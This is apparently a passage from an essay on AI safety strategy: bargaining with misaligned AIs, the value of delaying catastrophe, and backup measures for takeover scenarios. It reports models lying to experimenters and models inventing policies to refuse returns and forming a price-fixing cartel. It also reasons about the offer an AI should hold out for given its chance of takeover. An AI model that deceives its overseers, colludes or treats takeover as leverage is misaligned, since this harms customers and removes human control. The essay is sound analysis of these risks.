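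How much humans must offer an AI to stay loyal depends on what it could get by rebelling. Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of taking over, gets nothing if it fails or stays loyal without a deal, and values twice the resources twice as much. It should refuse any offer worth less than 1% of everything it could win, which by Soares's figure is hundreds of billions of billions of stars. If it thinks humans are only 10% likely to keep their promise, they must offer 10% instead. But if a single solar system would give an AI half of everything it wants, it should accept a trustworthy offer of one whenever its chance of taking over is below 50%. Better security reduces the offer needed because it makes rebellion less likely to succeed.

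Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* describes only one experiment on such deals, and it involved a model far too weak to take over. Ryan Greenblatt and Kyle Fish, who leads work on model welfare at Anthropic, tested whether the chance to object to unwelcome tasks would stop Claude 3 Opus from lying to experimenters. In one version, they also offered to donate up to $4,000 to causes the model chose if it objected. Claude took the deal more than 75% of the time, and the researchers donated the money. But offering a donation changed its behaviour no more than offering to take its objections to Fish did. The experiment is some evidence that a model will respond to an offer, but not that payment adds anything.

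An AI might also have good reasons to refuse an offer. Researchers often deceive models to see how they behave, so a genuine offer can look like another test. A model that admits to being misaligned also risks being changed by its developers. Finnveden and two collaborators want companies to label real offers in a way that models can trust, and to compensate models they have deceived in safety tests. Payment could also encourage the wrong behaviour. Transformer gives the example of offering $5,000 for each piece of evidence of past scheming, which might give a model a reason to scheme and save the evidence.

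*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that deals could look more like ordinary prompts that offer an incentive, which people then provide. That would let researchers build a record of keeping their promises. That record wouldn't help much with an AI's promise to spare humanity after a takeover, because by then nobody could enforce it. Deals are more promising as a way to buy evidence or labour that people can check before a takeover, so they are mainly a form of prevention.

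*AI 2040* includes deals with misaligned AIs in 2035 as a third line of defence, in case alignment has failed and the systems meant to control AI may fail too. An outside reviewer agreed that deals were worth trying but asked why anyone should expect the AIs of 2035 to keep their word, or to stay the same long enough for a promise to mean anything. In the scenario, lie detectors for AI become reliable only in 2037, so until then people would have to rely on tasks whose results they could verify.

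### More years, and fewer smaller harms

The good that people do before a catastrophe doesn't depend on what an AI does afterwards. Suppose catastrophe is 99% likely and a project delays it by one year without changing its probability. Eight billion people each get a 99% chance of an extra year, which adds up to about 7.9 billion years of life. If people who survive AI would live another 40 years on average, one percentage point of survival probability is worth 3.2 billion years to people alive today. For them, a year's delay is worth about 2.5 percentage points of survival probability.

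A small chance of causing a delay can also be worth a lot. If a worker has a one-in-a-million chance of delaying doom by a year, she adds about 7,900 years of life in expectation. Saving a young child's life through a charity adds only about 5.6 years if there is a 99% chance that everyone dies in five years. To do as much good by donating, she would have to save about 1,400 children, which would cost roughly $7 million at $5,000 each. Donating $1 million would do more good than her work only if her chance of causing the delay were below about one in seven million.

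Calculating the value of a delay is easier than showing that anyone caused one. OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 would be worth about 300 million years of life if it postponed a near-certain catastrophe by two weeks. It probably achieved much less, because rivals did not pause and the company may have made up some of the lost time.

The extra years might be quite unlike ordinary life. In *AI 2040*, only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, and the government pays everyone a dividend. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that people would have more than enough materially but would live through enormous social disruption. He also gives about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments follow Plan A, in which case people would still have had the years the plan gained them.

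Safety work can also reduce harms less severe than catastrophe. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School had 20 commercial AI models run a simulated vending machine business for a year. They told the models to maximise profit, but neither told them to behave unethically nor forbade it. Harvard Gazette's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that models invented company policies to avoid processing returns and agreed with competitors to fix prices. Three of them formed a cartel, which broke up when one caught another undercutting the agreed price.

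That study shows that models can misbehave, but it doesn't show that safety research prevents this. Better evidence comes from Anthropic's August 2026 experiments, in which automated researchers found training methods that reduced all ten of the bad behaviours they worked on. Reducing bad behaviour is the best-supported benefit in this part of the case for safety work, and people would gain from it even if catastrophe followed a few years later. But for someone who thinks trillions of future lives are at stake, that gain would be much too small to decide whether the work is worth doing.

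### Effort and ethics

People who work on backup plans could have worked on prevention instead. Gloor argues that because many people already aim for the best outcome, a few should work on avoiding the worst ones, which almost everyone neglects. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Focus areas of worst-case AI safety* similarly presents backup measures as an addition to alignment research, not a replacement.

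Whether an extra person should work on backup plans depends partly on p(doom). In one model described earlier, another safety researcher adds 16 in a million to the chance of survival, or only 0.16 in a million if the technical problem is nearly hopeless. At 50% doom, with the higher figure, she would do as much good working on backup plans if she improved takeover worlds by 32 millionths of the value of survival. At 99% doom, with the lower figure, she would need to improve them by only 0.16 millionths, a threshold about 200 times lower. But nobody has shown that a year of work on backup plans achieves even that, and some of it could make takeover worlds worse.

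The value of this work also depends on disputed ethical questions. Suppose an AI spares everyone alive and takes the rest of the universe. Someone who cares only about people now living might think this nearly as good as survival. Someone who hopes that people will settle other stars would think we had lost almost everything. Someone mainly concerned with suffering might not mind losing the stars, as long as the AI didn't fill them with misery. Sotala and Gloor (2017) compare how much of a priority preventing such suffering would be under several value systems, and argue that some of these risks have a reasonable chance of happening.

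Human survival might not prevent some kinds of suffering. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* argues that an AI aligned with humanity's present values could make people's indifference to such suffering permanent. A person who accepts this has less reason to measure everything else against survival.

If other civilisations exist, making a misaligned AI less likely to spread through space could still do good, because the AI would take resources that aliens would otherwise use. One calculation supposes that, if nothing from Earth spread into space, aliens would use most of the same resources and the universe would keep three quarters of the value it would otherwise have had. At a 1% chance of alignment, work on making a misaligned AI less likely to spread would then be worth about a fifth as much as the same effort on alignment. If there are no such aliens, and the universe would be worth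 nothing whether or not a misaligned AI spread through it, this work would achieve nothing.

Gloor believes fail-safe measures are good, or at worst harmless, according to nearly all value systems. This is plausible for reducing spite, since hardly anyone wants an AI that enjoys frustrating others. It is much less plausible for limiting an AI's ambitions or its spread through space, because even people who agree about ethics can disagree about whether the result would be better.
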